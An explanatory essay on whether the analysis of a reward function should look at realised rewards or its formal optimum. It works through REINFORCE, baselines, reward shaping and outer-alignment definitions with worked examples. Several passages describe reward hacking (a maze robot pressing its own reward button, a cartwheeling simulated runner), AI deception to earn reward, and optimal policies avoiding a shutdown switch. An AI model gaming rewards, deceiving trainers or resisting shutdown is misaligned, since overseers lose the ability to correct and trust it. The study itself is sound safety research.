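# Should the analysis of a reward function look at realised rewards or at its formal optimum?

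## The exchange that posed the question, and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer system by scoring what it does. As the system acts in an environment, a reward function assigns the scores, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system so that behaviour that earned high scores becomes more likely. Engineers train robots and game-playing programs this way, and AI companies use it to turn raw language models into assistants. The reward function is meant to express what the designers want, but it usually does so imperfectly, because people can rarely write down, or judge on sight, everything they care about.

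AI safety researchers therefore ask what a flawed reward function does to the system that learns from it. They can examine the training record to see which rewards the function output and for what behaviour. They can also examine the function's optimum, meaning the behaviour that would score highest under it, whether or not any system has ever behaved that way. A function may have output sensible rewards on every occasion so far even though the behaviour it would score highest is dreadful, and researchers disagree about how much that optimum matters.

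### The thread of December 2022

The disagreement became explicit in the comments under *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), an essay by Alex Turner, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. The essay criticises a three-step strategy for building a safe system. Designers express what they want as a loss function (a score in which lower is better, so in effect a reward with its sign flipped), train the system on it, and get the system to care only about optimising it. The function would have to be what Turner calls a robust grader, one that never rates a bad plan highly, even when a very capable system searches for one. Turner thinks that finding a robust grader is unnecessary and probably harder than the whole problem of alignment. He compares a loss function to a chisel that changes the network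 a little with each stroke. Just as a chisel need not look like the statue, the loss function need not express what the designers want the system to care about.

One commenter, apparently Charlie Steiner, was unconvinced. Steiner has a doctorate in physics and writes independently about value learning, the problem of getting machines to learn what people want. The evidence that Steiner wrote the comments is indirect. They refer to "Goodhart Ethology", an essay in Steiner's *Reducing Goodhart*, and repeat the theme of a short post from 5 December 2022, in which Steiner argues that there are too many natural abstractions.

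A natural abstraction is a concept that the structure of the world makes easy for any learner to form. The critic reasoned that if there were only a few, designers could point roughly in the right direction and the system would settle on the intended concept, because it would be the nearest. If there are many and they lie close together, almost any direction the rewards point in leads to some concept, and nothing favours the intended one. A system's values could then drift by small steps, much as a person's politics shift with the surrounding culture. Errors in the rewards therefore matter, and the critic gave examples for a system meant to learn to value diamonds: the evaluator makes systematic classification mistakes, some software freezes for a few minutes, or somebody accidentally shows the system cubic zirconium. The critic described such errors as reflecting "unintended optima" of the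 evaluation function.

Turner replied that even if all this were true, a robust reward function was not obviously the remedy, since a designer might obtain one and still end up with a bad system. He added that carefully rewarding every situation the system actually meets is a far weaker requirement than a guarantee covering every situation it might have met. He then asked what "unintended optima" meant. The critic answered that people can name fairly unambiguous signs of the world going badly in cases they understand well, and that a reward function has an unintended optimum if it rewards trajectories that are obviously bad by those signs.

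Turner replied, "It seems not relevant if it's an optimum or not." He said that the scalar values the function outputs on "realized datapoints" are what matter. He added that he was stressing this because the phrase "unintended optimum" seemed to him to reliably trigger the stock thought that reward functions need to be robust graders.

That answer contains two claims, which need different kinds of support. One is that a number the reward function never output cannot have caused any learning. Anyone can check this against the update rule of a given learning algorithm, and for the usual algorithms it is nearly true by construction. It also means that the two men disagreed less about the critic's examples than the exchange suggests. If a cubic zirconium earns the reward meant for a diamond, the training record contains a wrong number, and what the system learns from it does not depend on whether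 some other object would have earned an even higher one.

Turner's other claim, about vocabulary, is that speaking of an optimum assumes without argument that something will search the function for its highest point. This is a claim about how researchers reason, and in the thread he supports it only with his impression of how such conversations go. A reader can accept the causal claim and still want to know where the optimum lies. Each round of training changes how the system behaves, and so which numbers the function will output next. "Relevant" might mean "has already shaped the system" or "helps to predict what the system will become", and the causal claim covers only the first meaning.

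Turner had made the same move in the comments under his earlier essay, *Four usages of loss in AI*. A commenter there thought it reasonable to speak of a failure of outer alignment when a reward function rewards behaviour that the designer did not want. Outer alignment is roughly the property that a system optimising the function would do what its designers intend. Turner preferred to say "bad action rewarded", which describes only what happened in training. Another commenter, writing for ARC (the Alignment Research Center), defended asking whether a policy that behaves badly would receive a high loss, a question that Turner's phrase leaves out. If such a policy would receive a high loss, training will tend to correct the behaviour, and the remaining worries are failures of the training process and disasters that happen before the correction. The question covers behaviour that may never have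 occurred, and its answer is clearly useful to a designer.

### A maze, a coin and a button

A small example helps define the terms. A robot moves through a maze in which a gold coin lies six moves from the entrance. A person watches by camera and presses a button whenever the robot seems to pick up gold. Each press gives a reward of 1, and a move without a press gives 0. A run lasts twenty moves, and the robot can pick up only one object per run.

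The arrangement has two flaws. First, a brass disc three moves from the entrance looks like gold on the camera. Second, the button is in a dead end eight moves from the entrance in the opposite direction, low enough on the wall that the robot can press it too, by stepping into that wall.

The state, written s, is the situation at a given moment: where the robot stands and what it carries. An action, a, is a step in one of four directions. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, uses a similar grid for teaching, with cells as states and moves as actions. The remaining terms build on these:

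- A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written π(a | s).
- A trajectory is one run of situations and actions that a policy produces: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, here for twenty moves.
- The reward function R takes a situation and an action and outputs a number, so that the reward at step t is r_t = R(s_t, a_t).
- The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.
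- A realised reward is a number that R actually output on a situation that occurred in training.
- The formal optimum is whatever has the highest possible score under R, whether or not anything ever reaches it. For policies, it is the policy π that maximises the expected return over the trajectories π produces.

With γ set to 1, a run that ends with either the coin or the disc has a return of 1. The formal optimum is for the robot to walk straight to the dead end and use all twelve of its remaining moves to press the button, for a return of 12.

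Suppose that training consists of 1,000 runs. The robot picks up the coin in 700 of them and the disc in 40, finds nothing in 260, and never enters the dead end. The realised rewards are 20,000 numbers, of which 740 are ones and 19,260 are zeros. Someone who checks them against the recordings will discover that 40 of the ones were for picking up the brass disc, but those numbers cannot reveal the problem with the button. Someone who works out the optimum will find the button at once, but may overlook the disc because it plays no part in the best plan.

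If the designer had fitted a lock to the button before training, so that only the person could press it, all 20,000 numbers from the same 1,000 runs would have been the same. A learning algorithm that receives only those numbers from the reward function, and that starts from the same network with the same random draws, would have produced exactly the same policy. Yet the highest possible return would have been 1 instead of 12, and the optimal plan would have been to fetch either object. (Discounting changes the optimum again. With γ at 0.9, the disc is worth 0.81 and the more distant coin 0.59, so the best plan under the locked button is to fetch brass every time.) Two reward functions with different optima can therefore produce the same policy, which is the strongest point on Turner's side. This equivalence holds only while the robot stays out of the dead end. If the robot wanders in once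 and bumps the unlocked button, it receives a reward of 1 for a press that the person never made, and from then on the two functions train it differently.

If only realised rewards matter, a designer should focus on the situations that training will reach, which here means buying a better camera and leaving the button alone. If the optimum matters as well, the designer must also look for high scores that no run has yet produced, and block the ways of getting them before a capable system finds one.

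The verb "optimise" is also ambiguous. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, a paper from the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, uses it to mean running a search process such as stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in many small steps. This definition explicitly does not require reaching a global or even a local optimum. In that sense the 1,000 runs optimised the reward function, although the resulting policy scores nowhere near 12. A system trained to optimise R therefore may not do what scores highest under R.

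### The function on paper and the numbers from the machine

So far "the reward function" has meant a mathematical object, a rule that assigns a number to every possible pair of situation and action. It can also mean a part of the world, which in the maze consists of a camera, a person's eyesight and attention, a finger, a switch, and a computer that records the presses. Turner wrote *Four usages of loss in AI* to distinguish such senses. He discusses loss but says the lessons apply equally to reward.

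Turner's first sense of "loss function" is the physical one, the stream of loss computations that a program carries out during training. The second is the mathematical idealisation, about which people can prove theorems. For a network that learns to read handwritten digits, the physical loss is what a few lines of code compute on a particular machine, while the mathematical loss is a function defined over an idealised set of images and labels. Turner wants to keep both senses but would drop a third, in which a loss function "represents" a goal or is "aligned with" it. He asks what anyone should expect to observe if told that a loss function was perfectly aligned with the goal of writing good novels. The fourth usage describes agents that want low loss. He finds it ambiguous because such an agent might care about a low value in a certain memory register, or about making predictions that come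 true. One commenter agreed with most of this but thought it useful to keep a few loose words like "alignment" for problems that nobody yet knows how to state clearly.

The distinction between the physical and the mathematical sense of "reward function" affects what the optimum is. The designer of the maze might write that R is 1 when the robot picks up gold and 0 otherwise, in which case the optimal plan is to fetch the coin. A function that describes the switch, and gives 1 whenever its contacts close, has the twelve presses as its optimum. A function that describes the computer's memory might have a third optimum that involves neither the coin nor the button. So "the optimum of the reward function" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies which mathematical function represents the apparatus. Realised rewards don't have this problem, because they are the numbers that reached the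 learning algorithm. People who warn about optima generally have the apparatus in mind, errors included, and they should describe it.

The ARC commenter pointed out that the physical implementation matters most when the loss depends on the measured results of an action. If a system learns by imitating demonstrations, or if people judge its steps instead of its results, gradient descent does not select policies that act on the world to change how the loss is produced. If the person in the maze had shown the robot the way and trained it to copy the route, the position of the button would have been harmless. The commenter allowed that a policy might still interfere with the learning process in other ways.

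Turner's mechanical view of reward goes back to another of his essays, *Reward is not the optimization target*, which contrasts reward with a utility function. A utility function ranks outcomes by how good they are, so it is natural to ask which outcome it ranks highest. On Turner's account, reward alters a network and is best not read as a ranking, which makes that question much less natural to ask about reward.

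Richard Ngo had already stated the causal half of this position in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), and Turner quotes him. Ngo lists the tools designers have for shaping an artificial general intelligence: the network's architecture, the learning algorithm, the training environment, and the objective function. He considers the objective function the most powerful because "samples drawn from it shape that agent's motivations and cognition", not because it defines what the agent wants. He concludes that designers should worry less about an objective's extreme optima.

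"Less" is weaker than Turner's "not relevant", and easier to defend. The step from samples to optima is sound as long as the extreme cases stay out of the samples, and how often they do is an empirical question. Looking at samples still gives reason for concern. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) warn that advanced systems could learn to act deceptively in order to receive higher reward. A deception that works during training earns a realised reward like any other, because the person at the camera sees gold and presses the button, and the reward is recorded as a 1.

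## How realised rewards change a policy

Turner's causal claim is about update rules, the formulas a learning algorithm uses to turn rewards into changes in a network. His reason for making it is clearest in one of the oldest of these rules, which comes from REINFORCE, a class of algorithms that Williams (1992) described and named in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. Most of the methods that AI companies use to train language models by reinforcement are variations on REINFORCE.

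### Deriving the update

Consider a single decision. A policy with adjustable weights θ takes action a with probability π(a), and the reward function outputs R(a). If the policy made this decision over and over, its average reward would be

J(θ) = Σ π(a) R(a),

where the sum runs over all the actions. To raise J, an algorithm can move the weights along the gradient ∇J, the direction in which J climbs fastest. The rewards themselves do not depend on the weights, so

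∇J = Σ R(a) ∇π(a).

This sum includes actions that the policy has never tried, and a learner cannot compute it from experience. A fact about logarithms helps. The gradient of log π(a) is ∇π(a) divided by π(a), which means that ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇log π(a). Substituting this gives

∇J = Σ π(a) · R(a) ∇log π(a).

Now the sum is an average, in which each action has the weight π(a) with which the policy takes it, and a learner can estimate an average by sampling. It takes one action, receives a reward r, and changes the weights by

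Δθ = α r ∇log π(a),

where α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The term ∇log π(a) is the direction in which the weights must move to make action a more likely. It depends only on the network and on the action taken. The reward enters as a multiplier on that direction and nowhere else.

Many policies compute a score called a logit for each action and convert the logits into probabilities. For these policies, the direction raises the logit of the action taken, a, in proportion to 1 − π(a) and lowers the logit of every other action k in proportion to π(k). A reward of 1 for an action with probability 0.5 therefore raises its logit by 0.5α, while the same reward for an action with probability 0.001 raises it by 0.999α.

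The maze robot makes twenty decisions in a run, and the derivation extends to that case with one more step. The probability of a whole trajectory is the probability of the starting situation, times the probability of each action, times the probability of each response from the environment. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the action terms depend on θ. With G for the return of the run, the update is

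Δθ = α G Σ ∇log π(a_t | s_t),

with the sum over the steps t. Every move in the run gets the same multiplier. If the robot bumps into three walls on its way to the coin, the update makes the bumps more likely along with the useful moves, and only the average over many runs separates them. (A common refinement multiplies each move by the rewards that came after it, since a move cannot have influenced earlier ones.)

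Williams proved that the average update never points in a direction that lowers J, and that with a single constant learning rate it equals α∇J exactly. The proof assumes that the environment keeps responding to actions in the same way. If the person at the maze camera grows tired and presses the button less carefully, J itself changes during training. Williams also wrote that the objective of such a system is to search the possible weights for the point where J is highest, and that J is unknown to the learning system. The founding paper thus describes learning both as a search for a maximum and as a series of small updates from sampled rewards, and its theorem connects the two only on average.

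### Rewards relative to a baseline

The full REINFORCE rule subtracts a number b, the baseline, from the reward:

Δθ = α (r − b) ∇log π(a).

Subtracting a baseline b from the reward leaves the average update unchanged, as long as b does not depend on the action taken. The extra term averages to b Σ ∇π(a), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero. Individual updates do change. For example, a reward of 0 produces no update when b is 0, but makes the action less likely when b is positive.

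In the maze, 740 of the 1,000 runs returned 1 and 260 returned 0. Suppose the algorithm uses the average return, 0.74, as its baseline. A run that ends with the coin or the brass disc then has a multiplier of 0.26, and a run that finds nothing has a multiplier of −0.74. Suppose the robot then discovers the button in the dead end and starts to collect returns of 12. Once the average rises above 1, fetching the coin has a negative multiplier, although it still earns 1. To tell how each realised reward changed the policy, a reader therefore also needs to know the baseline at the time, which depends on the other rewards the robot was earning.

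Williams suggested using a running average of past rewards as the baseline. His analysis gave no reason to prefer one baseline over another, but he reported a general belief that comparing rewards with an average improves performance.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI introduced in 2017, trains a second network to predict the return from each situation and uses the prediction as the baseline. It also takes several steps on the same batch of experience and limits how far they change the policy. An action that turned out better than predicted stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than, say, 20 per cent since the policy took it.

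Group-relative policy optimisation, developed by DeepSeek, does not use the second network. The algorithm samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the multiplier is about 1.73 for correct answers and −0.58 for wrong ones. The multipliers would be the same if correct answers earned 100 instead of 1. If all eight answers earned the same reward, the algorithm would learn nothing from them.

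These methods convert rewards into multipliers differently, but they all use only the reward function's outputs on behaviour that the policy produced. PPO's second network makes predictions about situations that have earned no reward yet, but it learned to make them from the reward function's earlier outputs.

### Same numbers, same network

The locked button in the maze is an instance of a general result that follows from this common feature. Suppose two training runs, one with reward function R₁ and the other with R₂, start from the same network and use the same sequence of random numbers for the policy's choices and the environment's responses. If R₁ and R₂ agree on every situation and action that occurs in the first run, both runs end with the same network.

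The two networks are identical at the start of training by assumption. If they are identical at the start of some step, then with identical random numbers they take identical actions and meet identical situations. R₁ and R₂ output the same numbers for those situations and actions, again by assumption, so the update formula has the same inputs in both runs and produces the same change. The networks are therefore still identical when the next step begins. Repeating this argument for each step proves that they stay identical to the end of training. The argument also covers the baseline, PPO's second network and any running averages, because the algorithm computes them from the same inputs.

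The optimum does not appear in the proof. R₂ can have any values outside the sampled situations, including a reward of a million for the worst thing the robot could do. Turner makes the same point in physical terms. If an engineer overwrote the reward function's code after one update and restored it before the next, he writes, the trained network would be the same.

The sampled data include the network's inputs as well as the rewards. In the maze, the lock on the button leaves training unchanged only if the robot never sees the lock. If its camera picks up a glint from the dead end, the two networks receive different inputs and may learn different policies, even though every reward is the same.

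The assumption that the two functions agree on everything sampled also depends on knowing what the training run sampled. A designer choosing between R₁ and R₂ before training does not know which situations will come up, and may have to compare averages over many possible runs. Those averages can differ greatly even when most single runs would come out the same with either function.

### Three actions and a rare reward

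Suppose a policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001. The first action earns 1, the second earns 0, and the third earns R, which is 10 under one reward function and 1,000 under another. The policy draws 100 actions independently and then updates once.

The chance that all 100 draws miss the third action is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90 per cent. In that case, the learner receives only ones and zeros, and the realised update is the same whether R is 10 or 1,000.

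The expected update is the average over all the batches the policy could have drawn, and it differs from the update on a typical batch. For plain REINFORCE without a baseline, the expected change to the logit of action k is π(k) times (R(k) − J), with J as before the policy's average reward. J is 0.5 + 0.001R, which is 0.51 when R is 10 and 1.5 when R is 1,000. The expected change for the first action is 0.5 × (1 − 0.51) = +0.245 in the first case and 0.5 × (1 − 1.5) = −0.25 in the second. The table compares these figures with those for a typical batch, with all changes per draw and a learning rate of 1.

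| Change to the logit of | Batch with 50 first and 50 second actions, any R | Expected, R = 10 | Expected, R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | +0.25 | +0.245 | −0.25 |
| Second action | −0.2495 | −0.2545 | −0.7485 |
| Third action | −0.0005 | +0.0095 | +0.9985 |

The typical batch is close to the average when R is 10, but almost no batch is when R is 1,000. At this higher value, the first action's logit rises by about 0.25 in roughly nine batches out of ten. If the third action appears once, alongside 50 first and 49 second actions, the first action's logit falls by 4.75. Averaging these very different outcomes gives the figure of −0.25.

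"What training does" can mean the realised update from a given batch or the expected update, and neither is the same as the optimum. A batch without the third action contains the same ones and zeros under both reward functions, so it changes the policy in the same way and gives no reason to suspect that the functions differ. The expected update, however, pushes the first action up under one function and down under the other. Knowing only the optimum wouldn't reveal this difference, because both functions have the same best policy, which is always to take the third action.

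The algorithm also affects how much the size of a rare reward matters once it appears. Suppose a group-relative method treats the 100 draws as one group, made up of 50 first actions, 49 second actions and one third action. The third action's multiplier is 8.8 if R is 10 and 9.95 if R is 1,000, so making the reward a hundred times as large strengthens the push towards that action by only about 13 per cent. The first action's multiplier, however, goes from +0.37 to −0.10, because its reward of 1 is above the group's average when R is 10 and far below it when R is 1,000. Estimating how likely training is to find such a rare action over millions of draws takes experiments as well as arithmetic, because each update also changes the odds.

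### Same optimum, different rewards

Two reward functions can also have the same optimum but output different rewards, and engineers sometimes arrange this on purpose. When a task gives a reward only at the end, a learner that starts by acting at random may go a long time without any useful signal. Engineers then add small rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping.

Careless shaping can keep a learner from completing its task. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learner on a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In Klassen's simplified version, each step gives a reward of -1, each step in the right direction adds 3, and arrival gives 100. A step forward and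 a step back then bring a net gain of 1, so a rider who repeats them for long enough collects more than 100 without arriving.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions to a reward leave the optimal policy unchanged. Each situation s is given a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be chosen freely. Each move from s to a new situation s′ then adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. Without discounting (γ = 1), the intermediate potentials cancel, so the additions along a run sum to the last potential minus the first. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) points out that a loop therefore brings no net gain. The bicycle would gain nothing from these additions by riding out and back.

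*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the general formula. If G is the original return of a run that ends after T steps in situation s_T, the shaped return is

G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If runs never end, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the middle term shrinks to zero. Because the policy does not affect the starting situation s₀, every policy's expected return then shifts by the same constant, and the ranking of policies stays the same. With γ at 1, the same result holds if every run eventually reaches a final situation with a potential of zero. Ng and colleagues also proved that any addition without this form changes the best policy in some environments.

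Suppose an agent is ten steps from the goal in a corridor. Each step gives a reward of −0.01, reaching the goal gives 1, and there is no discounting. Walking straight to the goal returns 0.90, and taking one step back along the way returns 0.88. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by ten, it rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Each step forward then earns an extra 0.10 and each step back loses 0.10, so each forward step before the last yields +0.09 instead of −0.01. The additions always total 1 over a complete run, so the two returns become 1.90 and 1.88, and walking straight is still best by the same margin.

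How much this changes learning depends on the algorithm. Shaping has no effect if REINFORCE updates the policy only after every run has reached the goal, and multiplies each run's gradient by its return minus the average return. Shaping raises every return by 1, so the average also rises by 1 and the multipliers don't change. With the same random numbers, training therefore produces the same network, even though the realised rewards differ at nearly every step.

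Suppose instead that the engineer stops each run after 20 steps, as people often do in practice. A robot that steps forward or backward at random, and stays put when it walks into the back wall, reaches the goal within 20 steps in only about 4 runs out of 100. In the other 96, the unshaped return is −0.20 whether the robot got most of the way or went nowhere. With shaping, a run that ends six cells along returns +0.40 and one that ends back at the start returns −0.20, so the robot can begin to learn from its failures. This benefit comes from the term Φ(s_T), which has to be removed for the theorem to hold. The term does no harm in the corridor, since an unfinished run can return at most 0.70. In other tasks, shaping with a fixed cut-off can change the optimum.

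Algorithms that learn from every step also respond to shaping. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the future return for each action in each situation and corrects it after each move. In the shaped corridor, even the first corrections carry information about the direction of the goal, which they lack without shaping. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner that receives the shaping rewards behaves like one that receives none but starts with the potentials as its estimates. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that the proof applies to learners that store their estimates in a table.

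Ng and colleagues tried distance-based potentials on a square grid. In Klassen's description, a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise, and each step gave a reward of −1. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 gave a rough estimate of the steps remaining, and the potential was the negative of that estimate. Klassen points out that the ideal potential would be the true value of each situation under the best policy. It would make learning easy, but an engineer who knew those values would hardly need to train anything. A badly chosen potential can slow learning.

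### Reward as a chisel

Shaping is also one of the main examples Turner's essay on inner and outer alignment uses to support its comparison of reward to a chisel. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws off the ground. The trainer does not value lifted paws for their own sake, and in Turner's view, anyone who asks which goal the treat "encodes" will overlook what it makes the dog likely to do next.

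Unlike the rewards in the corridor, treats for lifted paws are not potential-based, and a dog that lifts and lowers its paws all day would earn more of them than one that learns to stand. The scheme works because the trainer watches the dog and stops giving treats for lifted paws once it lifts them reliably, whereas Ng and colleagues make a permanent reward safe by protecting its optimum. Turner knows the work on shaping that preserves optimal policies, and has himself proved a theorem about carrying a set of optimal policies over from one discount rate to another. In the essay he says that such results, including his own, do not seem very helpful for thinking about alignment. The bicycle suggests that this judgement goes too far for an engineer who wants to leave a learner running unattended.

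Turner contrasts two descriptions of training. In one, training optimises the network to get a lot of reward. In the other, rewards supply a sequence of gradients on the data encountered in training, and each gradient also changes how the network will behave in other situations. Turner says that Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, likes to compare the first description to Newtonian mechanics and the second to quantum mechanics. The second describes the process more accurately but is harder to reason with. According to Turner, Shah advises people who use the first to be sharply aware that it is a leaky abstraction.

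It is not entirely clear when the expected update is a good approximation to the realised one in reinforcement learning, but the three-action example allows a calculation. For a batch's realised update to the first action's logit to typically fall within 0.1 of the expected one, taking one standard deviation as typical, the batch needs about nine draws when R is 10 and about 25,000 when R is 1,000. The approximation is good when rewards are of similar size and the policy tries every action fairly often. It is poor when a large reward follows an action the policy hardly ever takes, as is often the case with the reward function flaws that worry safety researchers.

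Turner accepts that the coarse description is sometimes the right one. In chess, the rules determine who has won, and he recommends rewarding wins without worrying about what a reward for capturing the queen would teach. He doubts that this approach suits a general intelligence whose work nobody can score as clearly.

The chisel image also implies more than the equations show. Under the update formula, a positive multiplier pushes the weights in a direction that makes the chosen action more likely in the situation where the policy took it. Turner adds that rewarding an agent for putting away rubbish strengthens the computations that led it to do so, and that these computations then apply more widely. This may well be true, but it is a hypothesis about how networks generalise, and the reward multiplier alone cannot confirm it. Turner wrote in 2022 that he would become more pessimistic about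 the project of understanding how loss shapes cognition if, within about a year, it had not produced experimentally confirmed insights that people would not have reached without the chisel view.

### Algorithms that evaluate rewards elsewhere

The proof that the same reward values produce the same network assumes that the algorithm uses only the reward function's outputs on sampled behaviour. Value iteration, a textbook method for small problems with known rules, doesn't satisfy this assumption. It goes through every possible situation and uses the reward for each action there, whether or not any agent has tried it. In the maze, it would find the button in the dead end without a single run.

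Relabelling breaks the assumption less obviously. Some learners store past experience and compute new rewards for it later. The designer of the maze might replace the camera, run the improved reward function over the recordings of all 1,000 runs, and retrain the robot on the corrected rewards. The 40 rewards of 1 for picking up brass would become 0, and the original rewards would no longer affect the result. Other algorithms relabel routinely. When a robot told to fetch the coin comes back with the disc, such an algorithm also stores the run as a successful attempt to fetch the disc, and uses the reward function to score it against that goal, which nobody had set. Two reward functions that agreed on every original run can disagree on the relabelled runs, and will then train different networks.

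A planner uses a model of the world to imagine possible plans, scores each with the reward function, and carries out the one with the highest score. Two reward functions that agree on everything the planner has ever done can still lead it to act differently, because they score a plan it has only imagined differently. The proof can still hold if we count every number the function outputs as a realised reward, including those for imagined and relabelled situations. But when a system scores thousands of plans before each move and keeps the best, those numbers include the highest scores it can find, and an error in one of them can determine its next move even if that error never affected a reward in training.

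## What the optimum of a reward function can and cannot show

A planner that scores thousands of imagined plans and keeps the best can get close to a reward function's optimum without any training. For a policy that learns from sampled rewards, the case for studying the optimum takes more steps. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and training larger networks for longer brings the policy closer to the highest possible score. A policy that scores near the maximum behaves much like the optimal policy. So if the optimal policy is dreadful, designers should expect dreadful behaviour from a capable enough system, however good its training record looks.

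### From higher reward to the highest reward

The argument's first step is sound, since Williams proved that the average REINFORCE update never points in a direction that lowers expected reward. But an update can only reinforce what the policy already does. Suppose the maze is a single choice between plans, and the policy fetches the coin in 70 per cent of runs and heads for the button in one run in a million. The expected push towards a plan is its probability times its return minus the average return. For the coin this is 0.7 × (1 − 0.74), or about 0.18. For the button it is 0.000001 × (12 − 0.74), or about 0.00001, which is about 16,000 times weaker. With endless training the policy might still find the button, but in an ordinary training run its return will probably level off at about 1.

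Skalse, Howe and colleagues note in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) that reinforcement learning often converges on policies well short of the optimum, and that better optimisation can change behaviour abruptly. Many researchers had trained agents on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, before Zhang and colleagues found a cartwheeling gait in 2021 that scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. The rewards in the earlier runs did not indicate that such a gait was possible. Greater capability therefore does bring behaviour closer to the optimum, but irregularly, so a long period without trouble is weak evidence that none is coming.

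A score near the maximum also doesn't show how a policy behaves. With the button locked and no discounting, fetching the coin and fetching the brass disc both give a return of 1, so a designer who knows that the robot is optimal still doesn't know whether it will bring gold.

### Optimal models and unlimited data

Despite these gaps, a standard definition in AI safety relies on the optimum. Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment", calls an objective function outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, is "intent aligned" (*Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, 2020). A model is intent aligned if perfect pursuit of the goal it appears to have would involve nothing that people judge bad or dangerous. An objective that rewards making as many paperclips as possible fails this test. A model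 that deceives its trainers doesn't count against the objective, because it wouldn't be optimal. It must misbehave at some point, and with infinite data this would lower its score. The definition is meant to separate faults in the objective from faults in what a network happened to learn.

In his essay on inner and outer alignment, Turner objects that "unlimited data" has no clear meaning in reinforcement learning, because the current policy determines the data that will shape the next one. For example, a person who likes sweets and has sworn never to see a dentist will never collect reward data from a dentist's office, however long they live. Unlimited data might mean trying every action in every situation infinitely often. Turner says he does not know what that would mean in the real world, where an agent cannot observe everything or always return to an earlier situation, or in what proportions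 the different situations would appear.

The maze has the same problem, because a robot that always fetches the coin could complete any number of runs without producing an observation of the button.

Hubinger partly anticipated this in a footnote. For reinforcement learning, he asks that the model follow the optimal policy on the actual Markov decision process (MDP) it experiences, a formal model that lists the situations, the actions, the chances of moving from one situation to another, and the rewards. Anyone with the full list for the maze can calculate, without any data, that twelve presses are optimal. This saves the definition but loses its link to training, because the calculated optimum includes the button even when the robot's own experience never would, however long it trained.

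Commenters under Hubinger's post also objected that a model could score perfectly by memorising the right answer to every input it had received, yet nobody would call it aligned for that reason. Since the definition covers all optimal models, one such model seems enough to disqualify every objective. Hubinger replied that he meant every input the model ever receives, including those after training. He also conceded that a reward function may not be well defined over the whole world, and that the concept of outer alignment then starts to break down.

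Another commenter asked how powerfully the imagined agent pursues its objective. A weak robot rewarded for beating someone at chess looks for good moves, whereas a stronger one might drug its opponent's tea. This is the best reason to look at optima, since the objective rewards a dangerous strategy from the start, even if the weak robot never uses it. The example also shows why a claim that something is "aligned" needs to state how capable the system is. Hubinger himself later wrote, in a passage that Turner quotes, that the biggest mistake in the terminology was to assume one method, in which designers first look for an aligned loss function and then aim for a model that optimises it.

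### What most reward functions have in common

One can also study the optima of many reward functions at once. Suppose a robot stands at a fork. On the left is a switch that turns it off permanently, and on the right is a room with three doors. The robot ends up either switched off or behind one of the doors. There are 24 ways to assign four different reward values to these four endings. Being switched off gets the highest value in 6 of them, and one of the doors gets it in the other 18. Turning right is therefore optimal under three-quarters of the reward functions, though none of them includes a term for survival or keeping options open.

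*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make optimal policies tend to seek power. It also shows that many environments in which someone can shut down or destroy the agent have these symmetries. In such environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

"Most" here means most possible reward functions, not most of those that people write. A designer who wants the robot to switch itself off can choose one of the six assignments that make this optimal. The theorem also assumes that the agent can observe its whole environment and that its policy is optimal, but a learner that has only turned left has received no rewards from the room on the right.

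Part of the conclusion holds even if the robot does not act optimally. Suppose it reaches its highest-valued ending only 40 per cent of the time, and the others 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the time. It still turns right in at least 60 per cent of runs under all 24 functions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the theory to a range of decision-makers, from optimal to random, including some that learn from their environment, because trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. Such an extension depends on which options the decision-maker chooses among. At the fork, a robot that picks one of the four endings at random turns right 75 per cent of the time, but one that picks a direction at random does so only half the time.

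In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner already called objective maximisation "an unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties people want from a powerful AI system, and cited the power-seeking paper in support. His later essay set aside that paper's discount-rate theorem as unhelpful for alignment, but the theorem is a lesser proposition, so he did not retract the paper's main result in the essay. He did give up a related hope of writing a utility function that was safe to maximise because it penalised power-seeking, and wrote that he might as well have hoped to jump off a building and float.

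### Two policies in the opposite order

Much of the worry about flawed rewards does not require an optimum. Skalse and colleagues compare two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, through the expected returns J₁ and J₂ that they give to each policy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If R₁ is the proxy reward and R₂ the true one, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, even if neither policy is near optimal.

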